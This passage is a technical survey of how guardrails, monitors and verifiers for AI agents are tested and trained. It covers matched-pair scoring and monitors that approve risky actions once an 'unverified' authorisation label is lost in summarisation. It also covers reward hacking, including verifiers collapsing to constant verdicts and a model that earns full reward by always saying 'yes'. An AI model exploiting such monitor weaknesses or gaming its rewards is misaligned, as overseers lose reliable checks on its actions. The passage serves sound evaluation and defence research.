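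### Gates that read the database

A program can look up a booking's fare class or an order's status. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four gates that do this for the airline tasks. One gate, for example, reads the reservation before a cancellation and checks whether its fare, booking time, insurance and flights make it eligible. If it isn't eligible, the gate blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.

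With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second experiment with different random seeds and three times as many runs, the rate rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement was in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

Reading the database helps most when the customer is wrong or lying. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate reads the booking record, while a judge that read the conversation would see the customer's false claims. The agents solved the task in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

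A gate can have access to the right facts and still apply a bad rule. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, which also avoided all 161 calls blocked by the cancellation gate but only 2 of the 42 blocked by a gate for baggage charges. These figures don't determine J, because they measure how many rejections were correct, not how many bad calls the gates caught. The gates also let a call through if their own code crashes, so a broken gate would accept everything. The system records these crashes, so someone checking the records could discover the problem.

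The four gates were written for the same tasks Reddy and colleagues tested them on, and new tasks might expose more faulty rules. The gates also can't help where the tools already enforce the policy, as many do in the retail domain. The success rate there was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with a similar set, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Rules compiled from the written policy

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to translate the policy into rules once, before the agent starts work. A program then enforces the rules using facts from tool results and the customer's messages, and ignores anything the agent merely claims. A separate set of hand-written rules measured how many of the writes that went through broke the policy:

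| Domain | Gate | Writes | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | None | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline | NOMOS | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail | None | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail | NOMOS | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

A gate that blocked every write would have no violations, so these shares don't prove that the gate can tell violating writes from acceptable ones. This is a real concern for the airline tasks, where writes fell from 353 to 116. But the share of airline episodes that succeeded without any violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, which would be unlikely if the gate were blocking writes indiscriminately. In retail, violations fell by almost four-fifths while the number of writes barely changed.

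Yu and colleagues also built a gate in which a language model reads the full conversation before each write. Its success rate on airline tasks was 47.2%, close to the 47.6% for the compiled rules, but episodes took 74% longer. A language model can therefore do this job if it has the necessary evidence, which suggests that Im's gates failed for a reason other than their use of a language model. The choice of model still matters, because with a locally run model as the verifier, the share of tasks solved in all five trials was 16%, half that of the compiled rules.

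Compiled rules can also collapse. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should request it. When Yu and colleagues replayed the rule on recorded episodes that had ended successfully, it refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition refused none of 44 calls to a tool that restores suspended phone lines. Across both tools, the gate refused about half of the calls, so someone looking only at the combined rate might not have noticed that it was nearly constant on each tool.

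To check their hand-written reference rules, Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 writes. It agreed with the rules on half of them, with a kappa of −0.01, about what random guessing would produce. When the judge saw only the policy clauses that the rules covered, there were 77 disagreements. In 43, the judge and the rules interpreted the requirement for customer confirmation differently, for example on whether one "yes" could cover several changes. In 30, the judge was wrong about a fact that the records settled, such as whether a flight had already departed. In 3, the rules had missed a real violation, and one case remained unresolved. A kappa near 0 can therefore mean that two evaluators apply different standards or that one of them is uninformative.

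The judge also helped expose a mistake that the compiled gate shared with the reference rules. On recorded airline episodes, all 228 of the gate's refusals matched the reference rules. But the judge flagged some refusals of cabin upgrades on basic-economy tickets, and the policy allows such upgrades if the flights stay the same. At least four of the refusals were wrong, and the reference rules had counted them as correct.

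## Guardrails tested on the same operation with and without permission

In a test like Im's, a judge can separate some bad episodes from good ones by the type of operation alone. For example, a gate might reject every deletion and accept every read, no matter who asked, so its verdict would always be the same for a given operation.

Overall figures can hide this. Suppose 1,000 actions consist of 100 deletions, 80 of them unauthorised, and 900 reads, 18 of them unauthorised.

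| Actions | Unauthorised actions rejected | Authorised actions rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Reads | 0 of 18 | 0 of 882 | 0 |
| All | 80 of 98 | 20 of 902 | 0.79 |

The gate is 96.2% accurate and has a J of 0.79, because in this traffic the type of operation is good evidence of whether someone authorised it. But it blocks every authorised deletion and lets through every unauthorised read.

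A tester can find the failure by keeping the operation the same and changing only the permission. In an example from *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, an agent is allowed to send a drafted message if the user asked it to, but not if the user asked only for a draft.

### Why pair scoring exposes the failure

Suppose each pair in a test contains a permitted and a forbidden version of one operation. A gate that ignores permission gives both versions the same verdict, so it gets exactly one right in each pair, which is 50% of items and 0% of pairs. A gate that decides each item at random with equal odds also gets 50% of items right on average, but it gets both versions right in 25% of pairs.

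The coin-tossing gate is no more informative, because it also gets 25% of pairs backwards, accepting the forbidden version and rejecting the permitted one. On matched pairs, J is the share of pairs the gate gets right minus the share it gets backwards, because a pair in which it rejects both versions adds equally to the catch rate and the false-block rate, and a pair in which it accepts both adds to neither. J is therefore 0 for both gates, but pair accuracy distinguishes the gate that ignores permission from the one that guesses.

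Pair scoring can also reveal a poor threshold. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested models that assign a probability to each possible decision. On 2,400 pairs, a model called Perplexity Decider assigned "yes" a higher probability in the case where it was correct than in the case where "no" was correct in 92.3% of pairs, but it answered both cases correctly in only 74.1%. In one pair, a slightly higher shipping fee pushed an order over its price limit. The model gave a probability of 0.86 that the order met the conditions with the lower fee and 0.84 with the higher fee, so it ranked the two versions correctly but accepted both. This resembles Gate D, but a single new threshold might not fix it, since a threshold of 0.85 would separate this pair but could misclassify cases in other pairs.

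### Forty operations in four contexts

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to guardrails, another name for gates placed in front of AI agents, in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They wrote 50 scenarios and used 10 for development and 40 for testing. Each scenario has a fixed policy and one fully specified operation, including details such as the amount and recipient of a payment. It also has four contexts with different evidence about permission, so the operation is permitted in two and forbidden in two. In one permitted context, for example, the operation is a $75 refund and an active delegation covers refunds up to $100. Other contexts change the scope, status or issuer of a permission, or add irrelevant evidence.

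Three annotators with security experience independently labelled all 200 contexts and all agreed on 186. When a gate accepted an operation, a program carried it out in a test environment and checked the result, such as a changed account balance. If the program couldn't read the gate's verdict, it didn't run the operation.

Jing and colleagues tested eight gates. Three were models that received an authorisation policy in their prompt, and four were safety tools that accept a custom policy through their own interface. The eighth, Qwen3Guard, looks for a fixed list of harmful content and served as a control. Each scenario contains four possible pairs of a permitted and a forbidden context, so the published results for each scenario determine the outcomes of 160 pairs:

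| Gate | Forbidden requests let through (of 80) | Permitted requests blocked (of 80) | Invalid outputs (of 160) | Pairs right | Pairs backwards | Scenarios with the same outcome in all four contexts (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 15 | 0 | 74% | 0% | 6 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 8 | 0 | 73% | 0% | 6 |
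| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 | 0 | 67% | 2% | 5 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 4 | 12 | 25% | 3% | 22 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 35 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 34 | 67 | 8% | 9% | 28 |

Two gates made no errors, so a language model can do this task when given the evidence. Qwen3Guard accepted all four contexts in 35 scenarios, which is unsurprising for a gate that looks for harmful content. It also blocked nothing in Wu and colleagues' test. Nemotron got 25% of pairs right, the same as coin-tossing, but got only 3% backwards, so its verdicts contained some information about permission.

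PolicyGuard's results look most like those of a gate that judges by operation. It let all four requests through in 17 scenarios and none in 11. But it let through 93 requests and gave invalid outputs on the other 67, so every verdict that the program could read was "accept". Some of the invalid outputs may have been attempted rejections. Even if all of them were, J would be about 0, because they fell on 33 forbidden requests and 34 permitted ones.

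Jing and colleagues also tested three of the gates on 1,215 requests taken from public examples for two access-control programs, OpenFGA and Cedar, which supplied the correct answers. Safeguard did much worse here, rejecting 174 of 767 permitted requests. One came from an employee who wanted to view an expense she had submitted herself. The set includes 24 pairs in which the same request is permitted in one state of the records and forbidden in another:

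| Gate | All requests right | Both members of a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 23 of 24 |
| Safeguard | 84.2% | 20 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 4 of 24 |

Qwen3.5-9B approved 86% of all permitted requests and rejected 42% of forbidden ones. If its two verdicts in each pair were independent, it would get both right in about 36% of pairs at those rates, but it did so in only 17%. This suggests that it often gave both versions the same answer, though the pairs come from only 14 policies.

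### One model, four ways of asking

The failure may lie in the way the question is put to the model. Jing and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the same evidence and asked for its verdict in four ways:

| Form of the question | Forbidden requests let through (of 80) | Permitted requests blocked (of 80) | Invalid outputs (of 160) | All four contexts right (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 5 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
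| Verdict with findings and evidence | 0 | 70 | 125 | 0 |
| The same, with a valid format enforced | 0 | 9 | 0 | 34 |
| NeMo's yes-or-no question | 43 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Asking for findings and evidence blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of them were blocked only because the output was invalid. Invalid outputs also blocked most permitted requests. Enforcing a valid format restored the verdicts, which were good.

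The yes-or-no question was much worse. When Jing and colleagues repeated it three times with more random sampling, the gate let through 74, 60 and 80 of the forbidden requests, and all the permitted ones each time. In the third run, it approved every request, although the same model could distinguish the two kinds well when asked differently. As with Uniphore's diversity judge, a constant answer doesn't show that the model is incapable of the task.

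The better format allowed 13 more permitted requests than asking for a verdict only, but it blocked two that had previously gone through, including the $75 refund. The totals don't show these two new blocks. A company that depends on refunds might not accept that tradeoff.

### Missing permission and explicit prohibitions

Models notice an explicit prohibition more reliably than a lack of authorisation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, built 300 pairs with identical tool calls, in which one fact makes the call safe or unsafe. They asked six models whether to allow or block each call. The difference between the block rates for unsafe and safe versions is J:

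| Fact that changes | Range of J across six models |
|---|---|
| Whether an explicit rule permits the operation | 0.84–0.95 |
| A property or consequence of the action | 0.49–0.95 |
| Whether an authorisation covers the action | 0.38–0.69 |
| Whether the purpose, destination or audience is within bounds | 0.31–0.47 |

This fits Anthropic's finding that most of auto mode's misses came from mistakes about what the user had consented to. A test with only explicit rules would make all six models look like strong gates.

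The models were worse at distinguishing safe from unsafe actions when they chose the next action themselves than when they acted as judges. GLM-4.7-Flash, for example, had an overall J of 0.59 as a judge, but as an agent it took the proposed action in 100% of safe cases and 98.3% of unsafe ones. Developers should therefore test a gate in the form in which it will run.

A gate can also discriminate in one context and collapse in another. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor called AgentWatcher on 24 matched cases. When text returned by the agent's tools agreed with the user's request, the monitor flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones, a J of 0.71. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions, authorised or not. Pooling the two contexts would give a J of 0.35 and hide the collapse in the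 second.

### When an "unverified" label disappears

In these tests, the gate receives the evidence about permission intact. But in a multi-agent system, one model may summarise a request before another checks it, and the summary can omit evidence the gate needs. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) examines what happens when a claim of authorisation is passed on without the note that nobody has verified it.

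Hu wrote 16 safe actions and 40 risky ones that were acceptable only with verified authorisation, such as issuing a refund or giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Hu tested each monitor on every action in four conditions: with no claim of authorisation, with a claim labelled unverified, with the bare claim, and with a claim labelled verified. The action and the claim itself never changed. The bare claim left out both the unverified label and the statement that a planning agent had made the claim.

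Hu tested eleven monitors, nine of them open models with at most 14 billion parameters. These are the approval rates of seven of the monitors for the risky actions. For the open models, the rate is the average probability of answering "approve".

| Monitor | No claim | Labelled unverified | Bare claim | Labelled verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
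| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unverified and verified versions form a matched pair, so the difference between their approval rates is J. For the first five monitors, J ranges from 0.44 to 0.94. Without the unverified label, it falls to 0.06 or less, meaning these monitors approve unchecked claims at almost the same rate as verified ones. The other six monitors, including the four not shown, had a J of at most 0.22 even with the label.

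The first five would pass a test that deletes the label from the gate's input, because their answers change when it disappears. This also makes them vulnerable when a summary omits the label. Hu argues that a monitor should refuse any claim without proof of verification. This seems right for risky actions, but a monitor can't detect from a plain statement of authorisation that an earlier message contained a warning.

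Ordinary processing often removes the "unverified" label. In Hu's audit, models that summarised messages omitted it in 10% to 13% of outputs, and models that compressed them for storage omitted it in 36% to 90%. After both steps, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 0% to 5% when the label was present.

However, the label mainly made these monitors stricter, as the policy did for Sol, and not much better at separating risky actions from safe ones. With the label, they also rejected 68% of the safe actions on average, and Qwen2.5-14B rejected almost everything. After summarising and compression, they rejected none of the safe actions. Their average J for risky against safe actions was 0.29 before this step and 0.32 after it.

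### Telling monitors to distrust unverified claims

Hu then told six monitors that authorisation counts only if someone has verified it. With this instruction, removing the label no longer raised Qwen2.5-14B's approval of risky actions, and the monitor still approved 99% of safe actions with verified authorisation. Qwen2.5-7B also stopped responding to the missing label but approved only 70% of those safe actions. Llama-3.1-8B approved just 2%, making it almost a constant gate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the instruction increased the effect of removing the label.

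More careful summaries did not reliably fix the problem either. A better summarising model kept the wording about the status in 98% of cases, but one monitor still approved 43% of the risky actions and another approved 48%. The summaries often stated the authorisation first and moved the caveat to the end.

Hu recommends storing a claim's verification status in a separate field attached to it, which the monitor reads directly. The field would have to bypass the models that rewrite the text. When Hu put a status field in the text itself, one summarising model preserved it in at least 85% of outputs and another in only 10%. Hu did not build the complete system, so its effect on approval rates is unknown.

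### Constructed pairs and real traffic

Researchers can isolate permission in matched pairs because they construct the cases, but constructed cases may be easier or cleaner than real ones. Jing and colleagues drafted their scenarios with AI assistance. Two gates got perfect scores on them, but one of these gates rejected 23% of permitted requests on the formal policies. The annotators also saw all four contexts of a scenario together, which made the decisive difference easier for them to notice than for a gate that receives one request.

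The pairs are also not fully independent, because many share a scenario or a family of templates. The 160 pairs in the table above reuse 160 contexts from 40 scenarios, and the 300 pairs in *SameFact* come from 43 families of templates. Safeguard let through none of the 80 forbidden requests in Jing and colleagues' scenarios. The upper limit on its false-accept rate is 3.7% if each request is treated as independent, but about 7% if only each scenario is.

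Half of the cases in a matched test are forbidden, which is probably far more than in most real traffic. Even in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark that pressures agents to overstep, agents exceeded their authorisation in only 19.2% of delegated tasks. On Jing and colleagues' scenarios, 83% of Qwen3.5-9B's rejections were correct. If only 2% of requests were forbidden and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 9% of its rejections would be correct.

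A gate also can't improve its pair accuracy by rejecting operations that are usually unauthorised in practice, because each operation in the test is unauthorised half the time. The gate that rejected all deletions would get no pairs right, yet it stopped 80 of 98 unauthorised actions in the example. It may still be worth running if nothing better is available and someone else can approve the legitimate deletions.

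## Verifiers that collapse during training, and balanced labels

Matched pairs contain equal numbers of good and bad cases, which also helps when developers train a model to act as a gate. Most recent studies of such training concern verifiers, models that accept or reject solutions to mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, the verifier receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded verdicts more likely. The verifier's average reward is its accuracy, so a constant answer can earn a high reward.

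Suppose 90% of the training examples are good:

| Verifier | Average reward, 90% good | Average reward, 50% good |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Right on 80% of each class | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same discrimination, threshold set to maximise reward | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The third row assumes the two bell curves of signal detection theory. Under that assumption, a skilled verifier could beat the constant answer on the unbalanced data by becoming more lenient, although it would then catch only 32% of bad examples. Its lead would be less than 2 points, compared with 30 points on balanced data, so the reward on the unbalanced data barely depends on whether the verifier reads the solution.

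Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of collapse in *Critique to Verify*. Their verifier writes a critique of a solution and ends with "true" or "false". When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the verifier quickly moved towards answering "false" every time, which would score about 0.75. They report that sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem. This is the most direct evidence that balancing works, though it rests on one comparison in a short appendix.

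### When every verdict in a group agrees

Many of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several verdicts on the same case and compares their rewards. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) gives the formula for a verdict's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

Training makes verdicts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the verdicts in a group agree, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. A verifier that accepts a bad solution 16 times out of 16 gets 16 rewards of zero, so training on that group doesn't make it more likely to reject the solution.

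Verifiers rarely collapse to a perfectly constant verdict. If one rejects 1% of solutions regardless of quality, 85% of its groups of 16 verdicts will be unanimous, and most of the others will contain a single rejection. If the solution is bad, that rejection has an advantage of about 3.9, so the verifier can in principle recover. But if 90% of the examples are good, these rejections will fall on good solutions nine times as often as on bad ones, and there their advantage is about −3.9. On balance, training pushes the verifier further towards accepting everything. If good and bad examples are equally common, the two effects cancel for a verifier that can't yet tell them apart, so any consistent push must come from differences between the solutions.

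The pushes also weaken as the verifier becomes more certain. An analysis by Pan and colleagues implies that the average push on a case is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of accepting. At p = 1% or 99%, the push is a fifth as strong as at 50%. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that such weighting can stall progress on hard cases, and proposes giving more weight to cases the model usually gets wrong. Balancing is therefore likely to work better before a collapse than after one, when even a balanced set produces few groups with any disagreement.

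Training doesn't always stop completely when the advantages are zero. GRPO typically includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and this penalty still applies. It might pull a collapsed verifier back towards its earlier behaviour, but it contains no information about which cases are bad.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured how much training this can waste. In one experiment, the reward checked only whether a model's output contained the right decision word, not its reasons. Soon every output had the right word and earned the maximum reward, so 137 of 150 training steps provided no learning signal. The model's score on an exact check of its reasoning fell from 0.731 to 0.714, whereas training on the exact check raised it to 0.871. One remedy, dynamic sampling, saves computation by replacing unanimous groups with others. With a collapsed verifier, however, it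 would also discard the bad cases that the verifier always accepts.

### CoVerRL and the verifier that rejected everything

CoVerRL (Pan and colleagues, March 2026) trains one model both to solve mathematics problems and to verify its own solutions, without access to the true answers. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer serves as the label. Training on these majority-vote labels alone makes the model more consistent even when it is wrong. With one small model trained this way, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% during training, and only about 70% of the labels were right.

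CoVerRL uses the verifier to filter the labels. The verifier checks up to eight solutions that reached the majority answer, and the system drops the problem unless more than half of the verdicts are "correct". For each remaining problem, the verifier also checks a solution with the rarest answer, as many times as it checked majority-answer solutions. The verifier earns a reward for accepting the majority answer and rejecting the rarest one. After each rejection, the model writes six revised solutions.

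For comparison, Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with PAG, an existing method in which a model verifies its answer and revises it if necessary. In this baseline, the verifier came to reject almost all answers, both correct and wrong, so its catch rate was nearly perfect but its J was about 0. Since every rejection led to a revision, the model also rewrote its correct answers, and its final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. The accuracy of its first answers then collapsed too.

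Pan and colleagues attribute the collapse to unequal diversity. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to use similar reasoning, while wrong solutions vary widely. They argue that the verifier overfitted to the features of wrong solutions and could no longer recognise correct ones. The reward argument, by contrast, depends only on how many examples each class has. They required equal numbers of right and wrong examples to fix the collapse, but CoVerRL also changes the diversity. Its wrong examples for a given problem are repeated checks of one solution, while its right examples can be eight different solutions.

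With CoVerRL, the verifier of the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base became better at separating right from wrong. Its catch rate rose from about 22% to nearly 50% while its false-block rate stayed at about 5%, so J rose from about 0.17 to 0.45.

The published verification accuracies are harder to interpret. These are the figures for a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last column, calculated from the others, assumes that the model verified its own first answers.

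| Test | Answers right, before → after | Verification accuracy, before → after | Best constant verdict, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.1% → 76.8% | 54.0% → 86.5% | 76.8% |
| AMC | 25.5% → 47.6% | 30.9% → 70.9% | 52.4% |
| AIME24 | 5.2% → 14.6% | 12.9% → 58.8% | 85.4% |
| GPQA | 29.9% → 36.2% | 35.7% → 58.4% | 63.8% |

Before training, the model's verification accuracy was only a few points above the share of its answers that were right, so it was probably accepting almost everything. On AIME24, answering "wrong" every time would have been far more accurate than the trained verifier, despite the verifier's large improvement. The verifier may still be informative there, as Gate B was.

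### How much balancing explains

The comparison with the collapsed baseline changed more than the balance of examples. The baseline used a different algorithm, PPO, which compares each reward with a prediction from a separately trained model. Pan and colleagues credit both the equal numbers and the switch to GRPO for avoiding the collapse. They also removed or replaced other parts of CoVerRL one at a time, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. These are average accuracies over the four tests:

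| Version | First answers right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Random wrong answer instead of the rarest | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Only one majority solution verified | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| No filtering by the verifier | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| Standard limit on upward updates | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| No training on revisions | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| Verifier not trained | 33.4% | 33.5% |
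| Majority voting alone | 33.1% | 33.0% |

Training the verifier matters, since almost all of the gain disappears without it. But none of the experiments removes only the equal-numbers rule, so they can't show how much of the recovery came from balancing the labels.

GRPO may have done some of the balancing itself. If the verifier accepts 95% of right solutions but only half of wrong ones, the formula above makes the average push from a wrong solution 2.3 times as strong as the push from a right one. This helps only while the verifier's verdicts on wrong solutions are mixed. If it accepts 95% of those too, both pushes are equally weak.

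The labels may also have contributed. *PAG* (2025) reports consistent gains from self-correction and less "model collapse", its term for a model hardly changing its answer on the second attempt. Pan and colleagues kept PAG's algorithm but replaced the true labels with majority votes, so the failure might have come from an interaction between PPO, noisy labels and unequal examples.

An exactly equal mix isn't always necessary. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained verifiers for mathematical proofs on 20,904 examples, 66.5% of them correct. Helped by other safeguards, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps. On a separate test, the published accuracies imply that the smallest verifier's catch rate rose from about 44% to 57%, while its false-block rate stayed between 9% and 10%. It had become better at telling good proofs from bad, though it still accepted many bad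 ones.

### Resampling, class weights and balanced rewards

Resampling, as in *Critique to Verify*, is the simplest way to balance a training set, but it is hard to use when bad cases are scarce. With 20 bad actions among 1,000, a developer must either discard 960 of the good ones or repeat each bad one 49 times, which may lead the model to memorise them. CoVerRL samples extra verdicts on a wrong solution instead of collecting more examples, but this adds no variety either.

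Class weights keep every example but give those from the rarer class more influence on the update. *LaSeR* (2025) trains a model to evaluate its own solutions while it learns to solve problems, and compares training with and without class weights. The weights reduced the bias towards the more common class, and reasoning accuracy remained high.

Another option is to give larger rewards for correct verdicts on the rarer class. In the 90% example, a reward of 5 for each correct rejection and 5/9 for each correct acceptance would give the constant verifier 0.50 and the skilled one 0.80, as on balanced data. But standard GRPO cancels these weights. All the verdicts in a group concern the same case, so multiplying their rewards by 5 also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 5 and leaves the advantages unchanged. The weights must be applied after this normalization, as they are in *TRUER*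 (2026), which trains a model to check candidate answers. It gives extra weight to wrong answers that won the majority vote and right answers that lost it, because a checker that follows the majority fails on these. Weighted rewards can work in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as the one in *Critique to Verify*.

*TRUER* also uses a different reward. Its checker gives a score from 0 to 9, which the system converts to a probability, and the reward falls as the squared error rises. In the 90% example, a checker that always states the base rate would get a reward of 0.82, while one that is right on 80% of each class and states accurate probabilities would get 0.85. The constant answer no longer gets the higher reward even on unbalanced data, but the difference is small, so balancing may still help.

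Balancing the labels across the whole set can also leave large imbalances within individual sources. In the *ProofVerifier* data, one source had 1,252 correct proofs and 75 incorrect ones, while another had 80 correct and 635 incorrect. A verifier that recognised each source and always gave its most common label would be right on 80% of the training examples without checking any proof, much as a gate can judge an action by its type of operation. Developers can reduce this problem by balancing the labels within each source, as matched pairs do for each operation.

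### Correcting scores for the real base rate

A verifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad cases will overstate the risk when bad cases are rare. As with Gate B's rejections, the odds that a case is bad are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. In balanced training, the base-rate odds are 1 to 1, so the score's odds equal the likelihood ratio. If 2% of real cases are bad, the base-rate odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49, and the score's odds need to be 49 times smaller. On the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), this means adding a constant:

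corrected log-odds = log-odds of the score + ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ log-odds of the score − 3.89

A score of 0.90 has odds of 9. Dividing by 49 gives corrected odds of about 0.184, which is a probability of 0.184/1.184, or about 0.155. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.02, and a case is more likely bad than good only if its score is above 0.98. For a training set with some other base rate, the constant is the log-odds of the real base rate minus the log-odds of the training base rate.

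Class weights shift probabilities in the same way because, as *Misaligned by Design* (2025) explains, weighting the loss changes the prediction that minimises it. If a developer weights bad cases 49 times as heavily as good ones, the model's odds that a case is bad will be 49 times too high, and the developer must subtract the same 3.89 from the log-odds.

The correction doesn't improve discrimination. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, point out that a developer who can review a fixed number of cases needs only their ranking, and any strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves it. So a developer who reviews the 50 most suspicious actions will choose the same 50 before and after the correction. The correction matters when someone reads the score as a probability or sets a threshold by weighing the harms of different errors.

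The derivation assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities on the balanced data and that only the base rate changes in use, so good and bad cases must each still resemble those in training. If developers filled half of the training set with obvious bad cases, real bad cases will look less suspicious and their corrected scores will be too low. The correction also doesn't apply directly to a verifier that outputs only verdicts, because a reward for correct verdicts doesn't train it to state probabilities.

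### Missing evidence, wrong labels and other routes to collapse

If the input lacks the fact that makes a case bad, balanced training only removes the advantage of always giving the same answer. Accepting everything and guessing at random both earn 0.50, and the verifier needs more evidence to do better. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to evaluate agents that operate graphical interfaces. The judge learns to decide whether it has seen enough to give a verdict or should investigate further. Correct verdicts earn a higher reward if the judge reached them without investigating, so it has an incentive to investigate only when necessary.

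Balancing can make wrong labels more damaging, especially when the base rate is low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are bad and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. Then 19 bad actions and 49 good ones are labeled "bad", so 72% of the actions labeled "bad" are good. Only 5% of the labels in the full set are wrong, but in a set with equal numbers of each label, about 36% are. The *ProofVerifier* labels required five unanimous judgments from three models, and people who audited samples agreed with the accepted groups 94.3% of the time on average. That may be good enough when a third of the examples are bad, but it would be poor when only 2% are.

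If the error rates of the labels are known, training can allow for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats false acceptances and false rejections as separate kinds of noise in the reward. One of its corrections makes the reward right on average. With constant error rates, this correction subtracts the false-accept rate from the reward, then divides by 1 minus the sum of both error rates. That divisor is the J of whatever produced the labels. If J is 0, the labels contain no information to recover, and the correction would divide by zero.

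Response length can also cause collapse. The *ProofVerifier* models tended to accept proofs early in training, and their acceptances were much shorter than their rejections, which had to explain an error. Standard GRPO weighting favours short rewarded responses, so it strengthened these superficial acceptances. The reasoning shrank to almost nothing while the reward still looked good. The paper's "balanced token weighting" corrects for response length, not class balance. CoVerRL's verifier had a similar problem when Pan and colleagues turned off its extended reasoning. Within 100 steps, its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to almost none, and it verified less accurately than the version with extended reasoning.

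In *Soft-SVeRL*, a model graded its own answers against a checklist, and its reward was the share of items it accepted. Always answering "yes" earned the maximum reward regardless of answer quality, so balancing good and bad answers could not have helped. Without safeguards, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. The researchers added labelled examples, recent answers with the model's own confident verdicts as labels, and a penalty for accepting items in answers that had failed overall. The best version scored 77.0%. Too strong a penalty reduced the gain, probably because it also discouraged correct acceptances.

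## Average scores that hide constant answers

A gate that judges only by operation type can have a high overall J and a J of 0 within each type. The same can happen across tasks, because agents fail at some tasks far more often than at others. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task and an easy task ten times each, and nine of the hard task's attempts are bad but only one of the easy task's is. A gate rejects every attempt at the hard task and accepts every attempt at the easy one.

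| Attempts | Bad attempts rejected | Good attempts rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | 0 of 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Both tasks | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.8 |

The gate only has to recognise the task.

Pooling the tasks can also lead a developer to choose the wrong gate. A gate that catches 80% of the bad attempts at each task and falsely blocks 20% of the good ones has a J of 0.6 on each task and 0.6 overall. That is lower than the constant gate's pooled J, even though the constant gate can't separate bad attempts from good ones at the same task. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of the same reversal for AUROC and relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

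### Recognising hard tasks instead of bad runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors that estimate during an agent's run whether it will fail, so that a system can stop it early. The paper gives a real example with the same numbers as above, in which an agent solved one programming task nine times out of ten and another only once in ten. A predictor that assigns each run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within each task.

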